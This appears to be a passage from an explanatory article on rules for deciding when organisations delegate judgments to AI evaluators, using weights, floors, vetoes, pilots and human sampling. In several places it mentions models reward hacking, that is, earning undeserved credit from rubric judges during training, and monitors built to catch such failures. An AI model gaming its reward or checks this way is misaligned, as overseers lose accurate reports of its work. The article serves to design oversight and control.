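If the other three weights stay equal, the weighted score's verdict on proof checking reverses once the weight on stakes exceeds 0.375. Style ranking fails if the weight on its weakest criterion rises from 0.25 to about 0.36, and so does the code reward. The other two verdicts don't depend on the weights, because complaints always score 0.40 and safety transcripts never score above 0.50.

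If the verifiability figure comes from 100 wrong verdicts, the difference between 0.30 and 0.29 is a single verdict. Decisions near a pass mark can be unstable. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 students who had to pass each of three medical exams. All three exams had a reliability above 0.75, but a little more than half of the students who failed overall would be expected to pass an equivalent set. Failing a single exam was even less repeatable, so the number of exams was not the main problem. Few students failed, and most of those who did were probably close to the pass mark.

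The effect of moving a cutoff depends on how many cases are near it. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, raising the pass mark from 64.67 to 68.20 per cent increased failures from 21 to 26 out of 73. Among the five cases here, any admission threshold above 0.40 and up to 0.65 gives the same verdicts, because no total falls between those values.

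The scales can matter as much as the weights. Tofallis warns in *Add or Multiply?* that adding scores can produce markedly different rankings depending on how they are normalised. One common method gives the best case on each criterion a 1 and the worst a 0. Under it, style ranking's total falls from 0.65 to 0.58 and its verdict reverses, although nothing about the judgment has changed. Tofallis recommends multiplication partly because it doesn't require normalisation.

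Multiplication needs its own threshold, however. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average of the same scores, so reusing the 0.6 threshold makes the rule stricter. Style ranking scores 0.590, proof checking 0.518 and the code reward 0.505. With a threshold of 0.5, all three pass and the other two cases fail, as under the weighted sum. Style ranking moves from third under the weighted sum to first under the geometric mean, which would matter to an organisation that could automate only one of the three.

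### Disagreements that come from the form of the rule

Some disagreements between the rules disappear when the thresholds or weights change. With a verifiability cut of 0.3, for example, the matrix would delegate style ranking, as the other two rules do. The weighted score can also match the veto on proof checking and the code reward. With weights of 0.35 each on stakes and pressure, 0.15 each on the other two criteria, and a threshold of 0.65, it rules out delegating either task and still delegates style ranking.

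But no weighted sum can refuse both proof checking and the code reward while delegating complaints, as the veto does. The average scores of proof checking and the code reward on the four criteria are 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, all higher than the 0.4 that complaints score on every criterion. Whatever the weights, at least one of the two therefore has a higher total than complaints, so any threshold low enough to admit complaints also admits that one.

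A geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, can reproduce all five of the veto's verdicts. If stakes and pressure each have a weight of 0.45 and the other criteria 0.05, complaints score 0.40, while proof checking and the code reward both score about 0.32. A threshold of 0.35 then separates complaints from the other two.

A matrix of verifiability and stakes can't match the veto either, unless it penalises better scores. The code reward scores higher than complaints on both axes, so a matrix that delegates complaints would otherwise have to delegate the code reward too.

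If every criterion has the same floor, the veto must treat proof checking, the code reward and safety transcripts alike, because each has a lowest score of 0.1. Separate floors remove this limitation. With floors of 0.3 for verifiability, 0.1 for stakes, 0.1 for optimization pressure and 0.5 for auditability, the veto gives the same five verdicts as the equal-weight score. However, it would also delegate a judgment that scored exactly those four numbers, even though its equal-weight score would be only 0.25, lower than that of the safety transcripts.

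## Writing a mixed rule and testing it in use

Each of the three single rules leads to at least one decision that an organisation might regret, and changing the numbers often moves the problem to another case. A mixed rule sets floors on the few criteria where failure should rule out delegation, and uses a weighted score for the rest. The organisation should write the rule before anyone rates a case, so that nobody can set the floors to suit a favoured project.

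### Writing the rule

The organisation first decides which criteria deserve a veto. For each criterion, it can ask the people accountable for the losses whether any improvement elsewhere would make them accept a terrible score. If they say no, they should write down why, for example that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Later staff can use the written reason to judge when the veto is no longer needed. A criterion without such a reason belongs in the weighted score.

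People may not notice at this stage that they need a veto. *Sorting Subcontractors' Activities in Construction Projects with a Novel Additive-Veto Sorting Approach* (Palha, de Almeida and colleagues, 2019) describes a US$70 million brewery project in Brazil. The director of construction had sorted the subcontracted work into three classes by its impact on the project. When choosing suppliers, she found that some of the work was in the wrong class. The researchers then built a method that sorts by a weighted sum but lets a veto move an activity to a lower class. The study covers one project and one decision-maker, so it doesn't establish that the method works better in general, but it is a good reason to show managers what a draft rule would permit before they adopt it.

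Each floor should come from a loss that the organisation has said it can tolerate. The stakes floor can be calculated directly from that loss. If the organisation can tolerate losing at most €500,000 from one wrong verdict, the floor is 0.22 on the logarithmic stakes scale that ends at €10 million.

For optimization pressure, the organisation needs a pilot. Suppose delegation saves €5 per verdict and an undetected error costs €250, so undetected errors must stay below 2 per cent of verdicts. The pilot measures them at four levels of pressure:

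| Pressure score | Undetected errors | Expected loss per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | €0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | €2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | €4.50 |
| 0.1 | 20% | €50.00 |

The floor is 0.3, the lowest tested score that keeps the loss below €5. If an error cost €2,500, the floor from the same pilot would be 0.9. The organisation therefore needs separate floors for groups of judgments with very different losses.

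Only judgments that meet every floor get a total score. This saves some work and, more importantly, prevents anyone from using a total of 0.675 to justify overlooking a failed floor.

The total then determines which of the three decisions applies. For example, the organisation could delegate judgments that score 0.6 or above, require human review for those from 0.5 up to 0.6, and leave the rest to people. A judgment that fails a floor stays with people unless the written reason for the floor shows that human review would be enough.

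Within one kind of case, the organisation can let the judge's confident verdicts take effect and send the rest to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets the confidence cutoff from a tolerable error rate, using a sample of cases that people have labelled. If the judge is unsure, it first searches the web for evidence and passes the case to a person only if it is still unsure. One way to find the cutoff, described in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), is to start with the strictest one and lower it step by step for as long as the upper limit on the error rate stays below the target. For a target of 2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the organisation needs at least 149 accepted verdicts, even if none is wrong. The method assumes that later cases resemble the labelled ones, which is no longer true once a model trains against the judge.

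Finally, the rule should name who may grant exceptions, and that person should gain nothing from the delegation. Each exception should cover one judgment and one use, and it should have an end date so that one granted for a two-week trial doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

### The formal basis

*Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT* adds vetoes to a weighted sum. In principle, this could make the results inconsistent. Fernández, Navarro and Solares (2021), in *A Theoretical Look at Ordinal Classification Methods Based on Reference Sets*, give conditions under which a method sorts options into ordered classes consistently, and they show that a value function combined with vetoes can meet them. If U is the total score, then:

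x is at least as good as y if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y) and no veto applies

The method compares each judgment with typical members of each class. Suppose the typical delegated judgment scores 0.6 on all four criteria, and a veto applies if the judgment being compared scores more than 0.3 below it on optimization pressure. A judgment is then at least as good as the typical one if its weighted total is at least 0.6 and it scores at least 0.3 on optimization pressure.

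Fernández and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a judgment that is at least as good as another on every criterion can't end up in a worse class.

The same relation can give inconsistent results if an organisation uses it to rank judgments. Suppose three judgments have pressure scores of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and totals of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The first is at least as good as the second, and the second is at least as good as the third. But the first is not at least as good as the third, because their pressure scores differ by 0.5, which triggers the veto. A mixed rule should therefore sort judgments into the three decisions, and the organisation can rank the permitted ones by total score alone.

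### Epi-Logic and other recent designs

Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, proposes a similar structure for monitoring AI agents at work. The concern is that an agent may give fluent, consistent answers based on assumptions that no longer apply. Seven graded measures go into a weighted sum, including how far the context has drifted and how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. Three kinds of finding stay outside the sum:

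- the agent relied on information that something newer has replaced
- one of the conditions for using its current assumptions no longer holds
- it has violated a hard limit, such as a legal or safety rule

In Wetzk's example, a clinical assistant has to say whether a drug suits a patient with heart failure and depression, and it relies on a guideline that a newer edition has replaced. All seven measures look normal, so the weighted sum would not trigger a warning. The outdated guideline triggers a warning mode anyway, and the assistant tells the user that its information may not be current.

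The system responds differently to each of the three findings. A violated limit blocks the action or refers it to a person, and a failed condition makes the system look for a better set of assumptions. Outdated information triggers at least a warning if the system can show that something has replaced it. If the information is merely old, the system checks more closely. An organisation could similarly reserve vetoes for failures it has measured and let mere suspicions lower the score.

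Epi-Logic is untested. Wetzk presents it as a conceptual framework and says that separating the vetoes is a design decision, not a formal result. The paper lists eight hypotheses for future tests. One concerns whether outdated information helps predict failures that the seven measures miss, but none compares a veto with a heavy weight in the sum, so confirming all eight would not settle which of the two to use.

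Developers have trained models with mixed rules, though these rules grade individual responses and don't decide what to delegate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a response zero if it failed one essential criterion or only partly met two, and a weighted sum otherwise. Their models scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks involving images than models trained on conventional automatic checks of the answer. The veto may not explain the gain, because the two methods differed in several other ways and the main experiments didn't isolate its effect.

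*CARE* (2026) uses a simpler version, which multiplies the reward by zero if a response breaks any rule added to prevent reward hacking. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a failure such as advice that delays urgent care cancels the credit for only one dimension of the response. The reward still adds up the scores for all the dimensions, so a good result on another dimension can make up for the failure. Anyone who writes a mixed rule should check that the veto cancels the whole decision and not just one part of the score.

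### One mixed rule applied to the five cases

The rule first applies a floor of 0.3 to optimization pressure alone, then a threshold of 0.6 to the equal-weight score. Strong pressure makes other ratings unreliable, especially verifiability, so the rule uses a veto to keep points for those ratings from offsetting it.

| Case | Pressure score | Total | Decision | Who might object, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
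| 1. Proof checking | 0.8 | 0.70 | Delegate | A safety engineer, because no strength elsewhere makes up for a flaw that could kill someone |
| 2. Style ranking | 0.9 | 0.65 | Delegate | An editor, because most bad rankings would go unnoticed |
| 3. Code reward | 0.1 (fails) | Not scored | Keep | The research team, because retraining is cheap and people can't grade tens of thousands of programs |
| 4. Complaints | 0.4 | 0.40 | Keep | The head of customer service, because no score is terrible and customers will wait longer |
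| 5. Safety transcripts | 0.5 | 0.30 | Keep | The release manager, because tired reviewers may miss more than the evaluator does |

A band for human review from 0.5 up to 0.6 would change none of these decisions.

The research team has a good argument against applying the floor if it measured verifiability late in training, because the score of 0.9 then already reflects the pressure and the floor counts the same problem twice. The organisation could waive the floor for judges whose catch rate comes from a full-length pilot, as long as someone outside the team ran the pilot.

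The safety engineer's objection is about what the organisation values, so no measurement will settle it. If the organisation adopts the €500,000 limit on losses, the stakes floor of 0.22 will keep proof checking, which scores 0.1 on stakes, with people. If it doesn't, the organisation should say openly that a large enough saving can justify a small chance of a much larger loss.

A weighted sum without a veto could give the same five answers. With a weight of 0.4 on optimization pressure, 0.2 on each of the others and a threshold of 0.6, it also delegates only proof checking and style ranking. But it would delegate a training reward that scored 0.1 on pressure and 1.0 on everything else, because the total would be 0.64. Blocking every judgment below the pressure floor would require a threshold of 0.72, and style ranking, at 0.70, would then fail.

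### What to do after a refusal

When the rule refuses to delegate a judgment, the team can often change the judgment, for example by splitting it. Yu and colleagues did this for each criterion in their training reward. Where a criterion had a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracted the value from the response, and an ordinary program compared it with the correct one. The language model judged only what the program couldn't check. Without the program, the share of adversarial answers that wrongly received credit rose from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed. The improvement is modest, but training can reinforce even a rare mistake many times. Yu and colleagues also hid the correct value from the extracting model, because a model given that value may copy it instead of extracting the one in the response.

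Another option is to delay the effect of the verdict. A company could hold large refunds for two days, or release a model to a few hundred users before everyone else. This improves the stakes score only if someone can detect and reverse a mistake during the delay.

If the problem is optimization pressure, the team can stop training on the verdict and use the judge only for measurement. Suppose this raises the code reward's pressure score from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The total is then 0.875, so the organisation can delegate the measurement. The team still needs another reward for training, and it must not use the judge's scores to pick the best of many training runs, because that also puts optimization pressure on the judge.

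Adding an independent review can raise verifiability, but a second language model may not be independent enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 53,447 instances of undeserved credit from four training runs. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They could still make those mistakes on different cases, so a second model might catch some of the first one's errors. A person or a conventional program is more likely than a second model to make different kinds of mistakes.

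After any of these changes, the team should rate all four criteria again, not just the one it tried to improve. Besanson shows why with an AI agent that orders stock. One control replaces a wrong unit price with the correct one, which changes the quantity and value of the order. The corrected order may exceed the spending limit even if another control had found the original within it, so every control has to check the corrected order. The sequence of corrections can also matter. When Besanson applied two automatic corrections to 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, reversing their sequence changed the result in 86.

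In the complaints example, if people first remove every complaint that mentions an injury or a dangerous product, the stakes score might rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and the total from 0.40 to 0.50, enough for human review. Better logs might then raise auditability to 0.8 and the total to 0.60, enough for delegation. But the evaluator now sees a different mix of complaints, and if verifiability on this mix is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the total is only 0.575 and the judgment stays under human review.

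### Testing the rule on past decisions

An organisation can test a draft rule on past judgments whose outcomes it knows. It should count wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals separately, because they rarely cost the same. Suppose it has records of 60 kinds of judgment, of which the AI evaluator could safely have made 40. A wrongful permission costs €20,000 on average, and a wrongful refusal costs €3,000 in staff time.

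| Pressure floor | Unsafe judgments permitted (of 20) | Safe judgments refused (of 40) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 | €101,000 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 | €70,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 16 | €68,000 |

The floor of 0.4 looks slightly better than 0.3, but the difference depends on a single unsafe judgment. Permitting 2 of 20 unsafe judgments is consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 32 per cent. These records suggest that 0.2 is too low, but they can't settle the choice between 0.3 and 0.4.

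Past records also don't show how the evaluator would have done on judgments that people always made. The organisation can find out by running the evaluator on the same cases as people, without acting on its verdicts, and comparing those verdicts with the eventual outcomes. Wetzk plans to start testing Epi-Logic this way, by recording the alarms it would have raised.

The organisation should then vary the floors and weights to see which decisions change. Under the mixed rule, any pressure floor above 0.1 and up to 0.8 gives the same results for the five cases, but a moderately higher weight on stakes reverses the decision on proof checking. The weight on stakes is therefore worth debating, while the choice between a pressure floor of 0.3 and 0.4 can wait for a case that it would affect.

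Two teams should also rate the same cases without seeing each other's scores or the totals. The organisation should focus on how often their decisions differ. Scores of 0.70 and 0.90 for pressure may lead to the same decision, but 0.28 and 0.32 may not, because the floor lies between them. If the teams disagree on 8 of 40 decisions, the organisation should find out which criterion causes most of the disagreement and define it more precisely before changing any weights.

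### How many verdicts people should check

After delegating a judgment, the organisation still needs people to mark a random sample of the same work. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim works out how large the sample should be. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without any help from AI, N the number of items the AI has rated, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. Solved for the number of human ratings, n, Kim's formula is:

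n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Suppose the organisation wants the precision of 200 human ratings, which would estimate a failure rate of around 10 per cent to within about 4 percentage points. If the AI judge rates 2,000 items and R² is 0.7, people need to rate only 65 of them. More AI ratings would reduce that number further, but never below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The organisation has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the sample will be too small. If the true value is 0.5, people need to rate 106 items instead of 65. Kim suggests using a deliberately low estimate.

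People should check more of the work where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. One of Kim's examples has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. A badly chosen split of 150 and 45 gives the same precision but takes more than twice as many ratings.

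The formula estimates an average rating, in which false approvals and false rejections can cancel out, so the organisation should also count the two separately in the sample. A sample of this size is poorly suited to finding rare errors. If 1 per cent of verdicts are dangerously wrong, a random sample of 65 has a 52 per cent chance of containing none of them. Planted cases are a better test for such errors. Kim also treats human ratings as correct, which is a weak assumption for matters of taste such as style.

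### Signs that the rule is failing

Ratings that bunch just above a floor are an early warning, and an independent team should measure a sample of them again.

Exceptions can also become routine. If 12 of an organisation's 40 delegated judgments depend on exceptions, the written rule no longer describes how the organisation decides what to delegate. The floor may be too strict, which the organisation can check by comparing error rates for the 12 with those for the other 28. It should lower the floor for all judgments if the error rate for the 12 is no higher, and otherwise end the exceptions.

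The most dangerous change, using an approved judge for a new purpose, may not look like a new decision. Suppose a team gets approval to use a judge for a weekly quality report, and a few months later another team uses it as a training reward because it is already running. The judge and its instructions are the same, but the pressure score may have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. Each approval should therefore name a use as well as a judge, and the organisation should give each approved use its own access key so that it can monitor the number of requests. A quality report might need 200 verdicts a week, while a training run can need tens of thousands, so a sudden jump in requests would show the new use even if nobody reported it.
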